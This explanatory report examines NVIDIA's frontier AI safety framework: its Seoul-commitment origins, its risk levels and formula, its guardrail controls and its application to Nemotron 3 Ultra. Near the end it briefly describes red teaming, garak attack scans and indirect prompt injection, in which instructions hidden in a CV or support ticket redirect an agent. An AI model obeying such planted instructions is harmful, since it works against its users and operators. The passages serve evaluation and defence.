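# NVIDIA's Frontier AI Risk Assessment and how outside reviewers rated it

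## Why did NVIDIA publish a frontier AI framework?

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer explains how it will find, test for and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose main business is building such models, each have one, and so does NVIDIA, which dominates the design of chips for training and running AI. In *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (2025), Simkin, Pope and colleagues describe how NVIDIA would apply its existing risk process to a highly capable model. They note that the company had no frontier models under development.

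NVIDIA is a chip maker with no frontier model, so it is unusual for it to publish a frontier AI framework. It probably did so because it had pledged to. In February 2025 it joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges from the May 2024 AI Seoul Summit whose signatories promise to publish a framework, and it had published its own by March.

### Where the idea came from

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first company policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. The March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the published policies, describes them as protocols for keeping the risks of state-of-the-art models at "an acceptable level". A footnote adds that there is no consensus on what counts as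 acceptable.

Most of these policies are conditional promises. The developer names an ability that would be dangerous in a model, such as helping a malicious novice make a biological weapon, and describes how much of that ability would be too much. METR calls that level a capability threshold. The developer then tests its models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) more strongly against theft and put tighter limits on what users can get the model to do. If the developer cannot do either, it holds back the release or stops development.

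When METR first compared such policies in August 2024, it found only three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Seven months later it counted twelve. The deadline for the Seoul commitments fell between the two counts.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve of these documents, points to legislation that has since used them as a source and point of reference. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. That law came later in 2025, so when NVIDIA first published its document, the pressure to do so came from a promise rather than a statute.

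### What the Seoul signatories promised

NVIDIA was not among the sixteen organisations that had signed the Seoul commitments when the British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024. The UK government listed the large American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) alongside Cohere, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Naver, Zhipu AI, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. IBM and Samsung Electronics, which have large businesses outside AI models, also signed.

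AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the governments' text. Signatories agree to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, and to show how they have done so by "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" in time for the next summit, in France. The text gives further details in eight numbered paragraphs.

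Under Paragraph I, signatories assess the risks of a frontier model across its whole life, including before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They take into account what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it, and how well the safeguards work against foreseeable misuse. They should also consider, as appropriate, results from outside evaluators such as independent testers and their home governments.

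Paragraph II covers thresholds, the subject of much of the later criticism of company frameworks. A signatory sets out the points at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", then checks whether a model has crossed one of them and how close it has come. It should explain how it decided on its thresholds, take advice from trusted actors such as its home government, and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. A company can define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the context of deployment, but "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

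Under paragraphs III and IV, signatories explain how they will choose and apply safeguards to keep risk within their thresholds, including changes to a model's behaviour and security for unreleased weights. They also set out in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. They continue developing or deploying it only if they judge that the residual risk, meaning the risk left after safeguards, would stay below the threshold. The strongest commitment in the text is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold.

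The remaining paragraphs deal with upkeep and openness:

- **V:** keep investing in the ability to do all of the above, and take account of emerging best practice and international standards.
- **VI:** maintain internal governance, with assigned roles, responsibilities and enough resources.
- **VII:** be publicly transparent about how the work is going, except where disclosure would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. Signatories should still share the withheld detail with trusted actors such as their home government.
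- **VIII:** explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks and in judging the framework and the company's adherence to it.

The "if at all" in the last paragraph is a large concession, because a company that involves no outsiders can apparently comply by saying so. The text also doesn't define a "severe" risk, and it provides for no penalty and no body to check compliance. Companies may change their approach later, as long as they make the change public and give their reasons.

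The scope is also narrow. Every reference to a model or system means a frontier one, defined as a highly capable general-purpose model that can "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company without such a model therefore has little to do for now under most of the eight paragraphs. The obvious exception is the promise to publish a framework.

### How NVIDIA came to sign

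NVIDIA had made voluntary promises about AI safety before. The Biden administration secured commitments from seven leading AI companies in July 2023 and from eight more on 12 September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the eight as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, NVIDIA, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability.

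In 2023, those companies agreed to test their systems before release (partly through independent experts), share information about risks, invest in security against hackers and insiders, and help outsiders report vulnerabilities. They also agreed to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, prioritise research on risks to society, and use AI on society's greatest problems. The preamble to the Seoul commitments lists the same eight items in the same order, as "current best practices" that signatories affirm. That part of the Seoul text was therefore familiar to NVIDIA. The new parts were the thresholds, the promise to stop if safeguards fail, and the published framework.

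NVIDIA announced its support for the 2023 commitments in a blog post, which also reported on Senate testimony that its chief scientist, Bill Dally, gave the same day. Dally described "frontier" models as new, gigantic systems that exceed ChatGPT and other familiar models, and suggested that regulators had a natural role in making sure they were accurate and safe. He also urged the senators to balance regulation against the need to encourage innovation. The post briefly mentioned that NVIDIA maintained internal risk-management guidelines for AI models. In 2025 Simkin and colleagues likewise wrote of an "existing risk framework" that the company could apply to frontier AI. They were probably adapting something NVIDIA already had, which would help explain how a late signatory published so quickly.

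NVIDIA also joined the consortium that the US standards agency NIST formed around its AI Safety Institute. According to NVIDIA's *National Institute of Standards and Technology Launches Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*, the consortium has more than 200 member organisations, and NVIDIA plans to contribute computing resources and practices for applying AI risk-management frameworks.

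NVIDIA still did not sign the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Of the other companies that had joined the American commitments in September 2023, only Cohere and IBM were among the original Seoul signatories, while all seven companies that had joined in July were.

NVIDIA signed the commitments on 7 February 2025. That day the British government updated its web page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), with a log entry that mentioned "additional organisations" but did not name them. On the same day MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as NVIDIA, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. Magic is a Californian company that says it is working towards artificial general intelligence by automating research and coding. MiniMax and 01.AI are Chinese model developers, which raised the number of Chinese signatories from one to three. The four additions brought the total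 to twenty, the figure that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute also gives.

The deadline for publishing a framework was the Paris summit, which opened the following Monday, three days after NVIDIA committed to publishing one. MLex did not report why the company joined, and the British technology ministry did not respond to its requests for comment.

### Who wrote the document, and when

Barnaby Simkin, Nikki Pope, Leon Derczynski and Christopher Parisien signed the *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*. It is structured like a research paper, with an abstract and footnotes to academic work. The first page has the line "Applicable from August 2025" but no publication date or version number.

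That line is hard to reconcile with METR's March 2025 comparison, which already lists and quotes NVIDIA's document. Either NVIDIA published the document early in 2025 with an effective date some months later, or it revised the document in August and replaced the old file.

The text seems to have changed little, if at all. In March, METR quoted three passages from the document, one from page 1 and two from page 12, on regular review of the framework, restricted access to model weights, and limits on retraining a frontier model without safeguards. All three match the copy dated August 2025 word for word. The footnotes also suggest little revision, because Simkin and colleagues cite the 2024 edition of METR's comparison, which predates NVIDIA's policy. A thorough revision in August 2025 could have cited the newer edition, which includes NVIDIA.

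However, the December edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) credits NVIDIA with two elements that METR had not found in March: conditions for halting development and arrangements for accountability. New text in NVIDIA's framework could explain the change. But METR also credited Cohere with an additional element in December without showing a new version of Cohere's framework, so it may have read some documents differently the second time. The December edition gives version numbers for the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not for NVIDIA's.

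It is therefore unclear whether the August copy is the first version or a revision. These details fit an original with a later starting date, or a light revision, better than they fit a rewrite. A copy of the file saved in March 2025 would settle the question. NVIDIA may have chosen August because the European Union's obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models began to apply that month, but this is only a guess.

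Reviewers who read the document in early 2025 may therefore not have seen exactly the text that NVIDIA now offers. If NVIDIA did change its approach in August, the Seoul commitments called for a public update with reasons, which the first page does not provide. It is also unclear whether the company met the Paris deadline, since METR's report shows only that the document was public by March.

### The signatories that had published nothing

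NVIDIA published a framework, but several other signatories had not. METR's online index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six of the twenty signatories as having no safety framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR treats two more as special cases. IBM has summarised its existing AI governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung has published a safety framework for on-device AI. NVIDIA is among the remaining twelve.

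The index is undated, but METR counted twelve published policies in both March and December 2025. Of the four companies that joined on 7 February 2025, NVIDIA and Magic have policies among the twelve, but MiniMax and 01.AI do not.

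## How does the framework score a model's risk?

NVIDIA assesses a model in two stages. While still designing the product, a team carries out a preliminary risk assessment (PRA), which assigns a model risk (MR) level from 1 to 5. This level determines who must review or approve the model. In the detailed risk assessment (DRA), the team lists what could go wrong, scores each hazard from 1 to 64, and estimates the risk that remains after adding controls.

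The method seems to draw heavily on car safety. Its first-named author, Barnaby Simkin, worked on automated driving at NVIDIA and presented a forerunner of the method in IEEE SA's *Risk-Based Methodology for Deriving Scenarios for Testing Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023), a webinar on automotive AI. He took trustworthy-AI principles rooted in human rights and law, and looked for the risks to each one in a particular use. The DRA starts from similar principles.

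### The preliminary assessment

The PRA has three criteria: what people will use the model for, what it can do, and how far it acts on its own. The table gives NVIDIA's non-exhaustive examples for each and the review that each level requires.

| Level | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy | Review or approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR1 | Retail, entertainment, no intended industry | Object detection, clustering, recommendation, machine translation | Inference API (users send inputs and receive outputs) | Engineers document evaluation results |
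| MR2 | Manufacturing, financial services, education, agriculture | Image or speech synthesis, visual reasoning, text generation | Deterministic agent | Same as MR1 |
| MR3 | Healthcare, robotics, transportation, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Non-deterministic agent | Engineers document safeguards and evaluation results, with periodic review |
| MR4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, a wide variety of distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Completed DRA and approval by the business unit leader |
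| MR5 | None listed | A wide variety of undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent without user approval | Completed DRA and approval by an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee |

The highest of the three scores becomes the model's level. Suppose a hospital wants to use a text-generation model as an autonomous agent supervised by staff. Text generation scores MR2, healthcare MR3 and the supervised agent MR4, so the model is MR4. The team must complete a DRA and get the business unit leader's approval. If the agent could act without a user's approval, the model would be MR5 and the decision would go to the committee. Using the supervised agent in a shop instead of a hospital wouldn't change the model's level, because the agent's autonomy alone scores MR4.

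Taking the highest score is cautious, since a low score on one criterion cannot offset a high score on another, but it is also crude. Simkin and colleagues note that an object-detection model monitoring a shop entrance is riskier when it is fully autonomous than when it is supervised. Under their table, the fully autonomous version would apparently be MR5, the same level as a frontier model.

Another oddity is that the intended-use column scores "no intended industry" as MR1. General-purpose models often have no intended industry, and Simkin and colleagues see this open-endedness as a reason to worry about frontier models. The PRA therefore relies on the other two columns to flag the risk of these models. For a model that people access through a simple API, the level can depend on whether its many capabilities are "distinct" (MR4) or "undefined" (MR5), and NVIDIA does not explain how to tell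 the difference.

### Why safeguards do not lower the level

Ordinary safeguards don't change the MR level. An automated vehicle's perception module stays at MR3 even if it works perfectly and has backups, because a failure on the road would still be dangerous. This rule keeps teams from avoiding review by promising good safeguards. Teams get credit for those safeguards later, in the DRA.

Restricting a model's uses can lower its risk level. A team could reduce an MR5 model to MR4 by testing it under well-defined conditions and then technically preventing its use outside them. The reasoning is that a restriction removes some of the settings in which an accident could happen, whereas a safeguard makes an accident less likely in the same settings.

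Safeguards and restrictions on use can be hard to tell apart in practice. A filter that keeps a chatbot on the subject of banking, for example, is both. The distinction matters because moving from MR5 to MR4 replaces the independent committee with a business unit leader, who may well have a commercial interest in the release. A technical restriction is also difficult to enforce on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify.

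Risk levels can also rise. NVIDIA reviews its assessments periodically and repeats them if, for example, a component changes significantly or a hazard occurs often. If a product moves from transportation to defence, it goes from MR3 to MR4 and needs the business unit leader's approval before the new version comes out.

### Why NVIDIA does not use compute thresholds

A simpler filter would be training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. Simkin and colleagues admit that their method has "known challenges around reliability", but they consider its criteria "a more effective proxy for risk" than compute.

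In support, they cite the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on the components of safety frameworks. In that brief, the Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes capability thresholds as current best practice but leaves the comparison with compute to later briefs. It made that comparison in February 2025 in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which calls compute an "imperfect proxy for risk" because a compute threshold could miss small models with harmful abilities and overwhelm evaluators with large, benign ones.

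*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024), which NVIDIA cites elsewhere, explains that compute is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are already an imperfect proxy for its risk.

Newer training methods have weakened the link between compute and capability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, an early reasoning model. With a small amount of extra compute, o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48%. A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as developers train larger models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's 2023 threshold within months.

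Heim and Koessler (2024) make the best case for compute in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They agree it is an imperfect proxy, but argue that it is the most suitable way to pick out general-purpose models for further scrutiny because developers can measure it early and outsiders can verify it.

This is a good argument against relying on the PRA alone, since it too is only a first filter. Compute does not show whether a model is used in a hospital or a shop, so NVIDIA has good reason to want another measure for its many specialised products. However, outsiders cannot verify that a model's capabilities are "distinct" rather than "undefined" as they can verify compute. NVIDIA could have kept its three criteria and added a compute threshold as a backstop for its largest models.

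### Describing the product and its hazards

The DRA has five parts: use case specification, hazard identification, risk analysis, risk mitigation and risk evaluation. They run alongside development, which NVIDIA organises as a "v-model". Each design step on the left side of the V has a matching test on the right, so engineers check every requirement they set.

The use case specification covers the product's objectives, architecture and development process, and the people it affects. It also defines the operational design domain, the conditions in which the product should work. For a model that processes images, this would include what its surroundings look like. Engineers can use the description to choose test data. They must also note any condition that affects the model's predictions but they can't measure or label, because their tests won't cover it.

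The DRA also depends on how NVIDIA supplies the product. A complete system, such as the software in a robot, allows controls on the system, the model and the data. If a model has no specific use, the controls can cover only the model and its data. Web APIs fall in between, because NVIDIA doesn't know exactly what customers will do with the model but can record use and limit requests. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that there are fewer ways to reduce the risk of a downloadable model.

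Teams look for hazards in a repository that NVIDIA compiled from stakeholder consultation, market data and public databases of AI incidents. NVIDIA links each hazard to the assets it could affect, such as a model or its input data. The repository suits products with a known purpose. But a frontier model might have dangers that no one has recorded yet, so NVIDIA adds stress tests for four broad hazards, including cyber offence and weapons of mass destruction.

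### The risk formula

The team then scores each hazard. NVIDIA defines risk as likelihood × severity × observability, and breaks this down as follows:

**Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)**

| Part of the formula | Component | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Frequency | Very low probability 1; low 2; medium 3; high 4 |
| Severity | Duration | Transient 0.5; intermittent 1; permanent 2 |
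| Severity | Speed of onset | Gradual or cumulative 0.5; rapid 1; instantaneous 2 |
| Observability | Detectability | Easily detectable 0.5; hard to detect 1; latent fault 2 |
| Observability | Predictability | Localised 0.5; uniform 1; random 2 |

The names of the last two components are misleading, because a high value means a hazard is hard to detect or predict. Scores range from 1 × (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1 to 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64. The minimum is above zero, which fits NVIDIA's view that no one can eliminate risk entirely.

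Simkin and colleagues attach little meaning to any single score, since people perceive risk differently. They want a common scale so that engineers can compare different hazards, for example a safety hazard and a privacy hazard, and decide which trade-offs to make. But NVIDIA gives no numerical ranges for terms such as "low probability", so two teams could score the same hazard differently.

### Checking the worked example

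NVIDIA illustrates the method with a model that could spread disinformation when someone gives it an adversarial prompt. The initial risk score is 49. The team blocks toxic prompts to reduce likelihood, limits the rate of requests to slow the onset, and adds an implicit watermark (a hidden statistical marker in the output) to make the disinformation easier to detect. After these measures, the residual risk is 5. NVIDIA does not show the calculation. SaferAI, which rates developers' risk management, criticised this omission in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

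The table's values cannot produce a score from 49 to 63. Each of the formula's three brackets can equal only 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4, so the highest possible score is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and the next highest is 4 × 4 × 3 = 48. This comes from an independent check of the arithmetic, and neither NVIDIA nor SaferAI mentions it.

The error is small, and 49 may be a placeholder, since the caption calls the example a template. It could also come from an earlier version of the scale. If the starting score is 48 instead, the three controls can bring it down to 5:

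| Step | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before any controls | 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 1) | 48 |
| Block toxic prompts: frequency falls from 4 to 1 | 1 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 1) | 12 |
| Limit requests: speed of onset falls from 2 to 0.5 | 1 × (2 + 0.5) × (2 + 1) | 7.5 |
| Add a watermark: detectability falls from 2 to 1 | 1 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1) | 5 |

Most of the reduction comes from the prompt filter, which has to take the hazard from "high probability" to "very low probability". If each control changes only its own component, the only other way to get from 48 to 5 requires the same drop in frequency. That is a lot to expect of a filter when people write adversarial prompts to get past it. If the filter only reduced the probability from high to medium, the final score would be 3 × 2.5 × 2 = 15, three times NVIDIA's figure.

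### What "severity" leaves out

A more serious problem with the formula is that "severity" measures how long a hazard lasts and how quickly it begins, but not how many people are harmed or how badly. "Localised" sounds like a measure of scale, but NVIDIA counts it under predictability. This criticism is again inferred from the published values, and neither NVIDIA nor SaferAI makes it.

As a result, the formula can rank a nuisance above a catastrophe. A model with a very low probability of helping someone start a deadly pandemic scores 1 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 16, even with the maximum value for every other component. A translation tool that often garbles a word scores 4 × (0.5 + 2) × (1 + 1) = 20, because the fault has a high probability and is transient, instantaneous, hard to detect and uniform.

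Other parts of the process partly make up for the score's omission of the number of victims. The PRA gives higher levels to sensitive uses such as healthcare and defence, and the use case specification identifies who could be affected. A reviewer would presumably also notice when one hazard could harm far more people than another. But NVIDIA created the score to compare different kinds of risk, and such comparisons are unreliable if they leave out the number of victims. The omission matters most for frontier models, whose worst hazards may be very unlikely and enormously harmful.

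### Matching controls to the formula

NVIDIA groups its controls by the part of the formula that they should improve.

**Frequency.** The main control is NeMo Guardrails, open-source software that adds checks, or "rails", around a language model while it is running. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five kinds:

- Input rails check a user's prompt before it reaches the model.
- Retrieval rails filter documents that the system has looked up for the model.
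- Dialog rails steer the conversation.
- Execution rails check the model's use of outside tools.
- Output rails check the answer before the user sees it.

According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24, a rail can allow content, block it or transform it, for example by masking personal data. When a system uses several rails, one may catch a problem that another misses. NVIDIA also removes training examples that would make misuse more likely.

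**Detectability.** Developers can use NeMo Evaluator to test each new version of a model for weaknesses. Implicit watermarks help people trace AI-generated material after it has spread. NVIDIA encourages customers to add visible labels too, but does not build them into its own foundation models.

**Predictability.** A team can limit the kinds of input that a model accepts, or prevent it from browsing the web, setting itself new goals or carrying out long tasks. NVIDIA's licences also prohibit some uses but cannot physically prevent them.

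**Duration.** NVIDIA can roll a model back to an earlier version or withdraw it, and can hold safety drills so that staff respond faster to an incident.

**Speed of onset.** Rate limits slow down anyone trying to produce harmful material in bulk. Human approval of important decisions, identity checks on heavy users and a gradual release also give NVIDIA more time to intervene.

Some of these assignments are debatable. For example, NVIDIA lists software that blocks misuse under speed of onset, although blocking would also reduce frequency. The choice affects the score. Reducing frequency from 4 to 1 cuts the score by 75%, whereas improving any other single component cuts it by at most 60%, because NVIDIA adds those components in pairs. The formula therefore tends to favour measures that reduce frequency, such as filters.

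Many of the controls also depend on who runs the model. NVIDIA can enforce a rate limit or a prompt filter on its own servers, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without either. A residual score of 5 for a hosted model would not apply to a downloaded copy.

NVIDIA lets engineering teams choose the controls relevant to their products, with closer oversight for riskier models, rather than prescribing controls for each hazard. Simkin and colleagues explain that NVIDIA has too many kinds of model, in too many uses, to match specific controls to every risk and enforce them everywhere. For example, a rule that suits a chatbot may make no sense for a model that detects surgical instruments. Once a team has applied its controls, it compares the residual risk with the initial risk, documents any trade-offs between NVIDIA's principles, and records the results in the model card,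 a document that accompanies the model. Someone outside the engineering team must approve the assessment at MR4 and MR5, but not at MR3 and below, where a team can apparently choose its own controls and judge how well they work.

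## Does any NVIDIA model count as frontier, and what happens if one does?

No NVIDIA model seems to meet the company's own definition of a frontier model, not even Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA released in June 2026 and calls "frontier-scale". But the framework also contains a much broader test, which Ultra probably meets. If so, NVIDIA should have completed a detailed risk assessment and obtained an independent committee's approval. Ultra's model card mentions neither.

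### Competing definitions

Simkin and colleagues define a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that has no fixed set of tasks and "exceeds the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The Seoul commitments use similar wording but cover models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones.

Leaving out "match" narrows the definition considerably. A model that equaled the most advanced ones would count as frontier under the Seoul wording but not under NVIDIA's. Read literally, NVIDIA's definition covers only a model that is better than every other model in the world, and it stops covering that model once a rival matches it, even though the model would be just as dangerous as before. NVIDIA doesn't explain the change, which may simply be careless drafting.

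Both definitions also depend on how a model compares with existing ones. If several models could already help someone make a biological weapon, a slightly weaker new model with the same ability would not count as frontier under either definition.

The preliminary assessment uses a different test. Simkin and colleagues write "MR5 (frontier models)" as if the two were the same thing, and assign that level to any model with a "wide variety of undefined capabilities" or a high degree of autonomy. How the model compares with its rivals is irrelevant. The tests therefore give different answers:

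| Model | Exceeds the best (NVIDIA's definition) | Matches or exceeds the best (Seoul) | MR5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model that beats every rival | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General-purpose model level with the leader | No | Yes | Yes |
| General-purpose model some months behind | No | No | Probably |
| Object detector that acts without a user's approval | No | No | Yes |

The choice of definition affects how to read the abstract's statement that frontier models "are not currently under development at NVIDIA". Under the "exceeds" definition, the statement was almost certainly true in 2025. It is more doubtful if frontier means MR5, because NVIDIA was already making large general-purpose models. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a reference page on the Nemotron family, dates the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4-340B to June 2024.

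### Which dangers NVIDIA would test for

Simkin and colleagues list four hazards that a frontier model might present:

- **Cyber offence:** finding or exploiting weaknesses in computer systems.
- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** helping people develop or use weapons of mass destruction.
- **Persuasion and manipulation:** influence operations, disinformation and the erosion of democratic values.
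- **Discrimination at scale:** bias and unlawful discrimination.

NVIDIA drew up its list of hazards using its own risk analysis and checked it against existing research. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also names four risks. Three are much the same as NVIDIA's, but the fourth is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop a model. NVIDIA treats autonomy as a reason to raise a model's risk level, but does not list loss of control as a hazard.

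NVIDIA promises to stress-test models against "extreme but plausible scenarios" but gives no example. It does name public benchmarks. The most relevant is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that measures hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. BBQ and BOLD, which test for biased language, are reasonable choices for measuring discrimination.

NVIDIA's proposed tests for manipulation are a poor fit. TruthfulQA checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, FEVER tests fact verification, and GLUE tests general language understanding. None of them measures whether a model can change people's minds, and a very persuasive model could do well on all three.

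Simkin and colleagues admit that few public benchmarks target frontier risks, and suggest adapting others. MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks, could become a test for malicious code. MoleculeNet, a chemistry benchmark, could show whether a model can generate toxic compounds.

NVIDIA would fill the remaining gaps with red teaming, in which human experts try to make a model produce harmful output. It also uses garak, an open-source program that automatically tries known attacks on a language model. Simkin and colleagues call garak a "highest-priority assessment" before release. Both methods mainly test how easily someone can get past a model's safeguards. They are less useful for measuring what the model could do for someone who had removed those safeguards, which matters more for an open-weight model.

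### What triggers each protection

The framework provides for several further measures, but few have a clear starting point:

| Measure | Stated trigger |
|---|---|
| Approval by an independent committee | The model is MR5 |
| Only essential staff can access the weights, under rigorous security | The model "shows capabilities of frontier AI models" before deployment |
| Limits on fine-tuning without safeguards in NeMo Customizer, NVIDIA's retraining tool | The model is a frontier model |
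| garak scan | The model is approaching release |
| Warning other developers through NVIDIA's security bulletin | "Severe risk" |
| Withdrawing or deleting the model | "Last resort" |
| Risk teams intervene in development schedules or launch decisions | None |
| Pausing development | "When necessary" |

The trigger for restricting the weights is the most useful because it applies before release and depends on what the model can do. But it is ambiguous, since a model that equals the best in the world arguably "shows capabilities of frontier AI models" even though it would not meet NVIDIA's definition of a frontier model.

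None of NVIDIA's triggers for locking down the weights or stopping training is a test result, such as a WMDP score or a red-team finding. The risk teams have the authority to intervene, according to Simkin and colleagues, but would have to decide for themselves when a pause was necessary.

### What happens once the weights are public

Many of these protections stop working when NVIDIA publishes a model's weights. Simkin and colleagues partly concede this, but add that a downloadable model does not always carry more remaining risk than a complete system. That is fair for a small model that recognises objects, but much less reassuring for a general-purpose model that could help with a cyberattack.

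NVIDIA would restrict access to a frontier model's weights only "initially". Once it published them, it could not restore that protection, because withdrawing the model would not delete the copies people had already downloaded. The limits on fine-tuning apply inside NeMo Customizer, but *LLM Info* lists other tools for retraining Nemotron models, including Unsloth and Hugging Face's Transformers.

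NVIDIA has also loosened its licence terms. The framework mentions licences that prohibit certain uses, but with Ultra, NVIDIA switched to OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence that allows commercial use and places no restrictions on outputs.

According to NVIDIA's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the company published both the finished version of Ultra and its base model. The base model has not been through the later training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, so someone who wanted a version without that training would not have to remove it from the finished one.

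Even the compressed version of Ultra needs at least four of NVIDIA's B200 chips or eight of its older H100s, which rules out most individuals but not an organisation that can rent the chips. Openness also helps safety, because outside researchers can test the model for all four hazards without NVIDIA's permission.

### NVIDIA's move towards frontier models

The statement that NVIDIA had no frontier models under development now looks outdated. On 16 March 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced the Nemotron Coalition, a group of companies that would work together on "open, frontier-level foundation models". Its eight founding members include Mistral AI, Thinking Machines Lab and Perplexity.

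The coalition's first project is a base model for the Nemotron 4 family, developed jointly by NVIDIA and Mistral AI. NVIDIA had not released Nemotron 4 by August 2026. The announcement did not cover who would assess the joint model's risks. METR lists Mistral among the Seoul signatories with no safety framework, so NVIDIA's framework may be the only one available.

Ultra came out on 4 June, after the coalition's launch and before any Nemotron 4 release. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 55 billion of its parameters for each token, or fragment of text. NVIDIA trained it on 20 trillion tokens and designed it for agents that work through long tasks with little supervision. *LLM Info* reports 52 million calls to NVIDIA's hosted version over 30 days that summer.

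### How Ultra compares with other models

Before Ultra's release, NVIDIA promised in a white paper on the model family, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), that Ultra would offer "state-of-the-art accuracy and reasoning performance". But by August 2026, the company described its case for Nemotron as economic "rather than a claim to top a leaderboard".

The results support the more modest description. In the model card for the full-precision version, NVIDIA (2026) compares Ultra with six other open models, all Chinese. Ultra comes first on only two of the 34 individual measures. The table shows both of those and five others:

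| Benchmark | What it tests | Ultra | Best of the six rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert-level questions | 37.4 | 54.0 (Kimi-K2.6) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 56.4 | 67.2 (Kimi-K2.6) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 70.7 | 76.2 (GLM-5.1) |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions | 87.0 | 91.0 (Kimi-K2.6) |
| IOI 2025 | Olympiad programming problems | 570.0 | 585.0 (Kimi-K2.6) |
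| RULER, 1 million tokens | Finding information in very long texts | 94.7 | 94.2 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| OmniScience non-hallucination | Not making up answers | 78.7 | 74.4 (MiniMax-2.7) |

Ultra's main advantage is speed. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that the model generates text up to about six times as fast as comparable open models. NVIDIA left the leading closed models, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, out of the comparison. But Ultra trails the best open models on most measures, so it does not exceed the most advanced models in existence, and it is hard to argue that it matches them. It is therefore not a frontier model under NVIDIA's definition, and probably not under the Seoul one.

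The model is still very capable, and a model doesn't have to be the world's best to be useful to an attacker. Its score on the 2025 informatics olympiad would have placed it between the second- and third-ranked human contestants.

The MR5 test works better here. The card describes Ultra as a "general purpose reasoning and chat model" for agents, chatbots and other applications, which sounds like a wide variety of undefined capabilities. NVIDIA could argue that the capabilities are "distinct" and that Ultra is only MR4. But NVIDIA must complete a detailed risk assessment at either level, so the framework should apply to Ultra even if it is not a frontier model.

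### What NVIDIA reported about Ultra's safety

NVIDIA (2026) does not mention the frontier framework, an MR level, a detailed risk assessment or garak in Ultra's card. The card does show some signs of the wider process, since NVIDIA recommends the v-model for testing applications built on Ultra and says it limited people's access during development to what they needed.

The card includes a recognisable test for only one of the four hazards, discrimination. NVIDIA used BBQ, a benchmark the framework suggests, but tested only in English, and the card does not give the score. It has no test of whether Ultra could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, or manipulate people. NVIDIA did evaluate the model with a content-safety dataset. Such a test may include questions about weapons or crime, but it shows what a model will answer rather than what it can do.

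The technical report's chapters on training and evaluation don't mention the framework or tests for those three hazards either, but they do describe safety training. NVIDIA used about 135,000 examples in seven languages to teach Ultra to follow its safety policies. It also trained the model to resist indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a CV or a support ticket.

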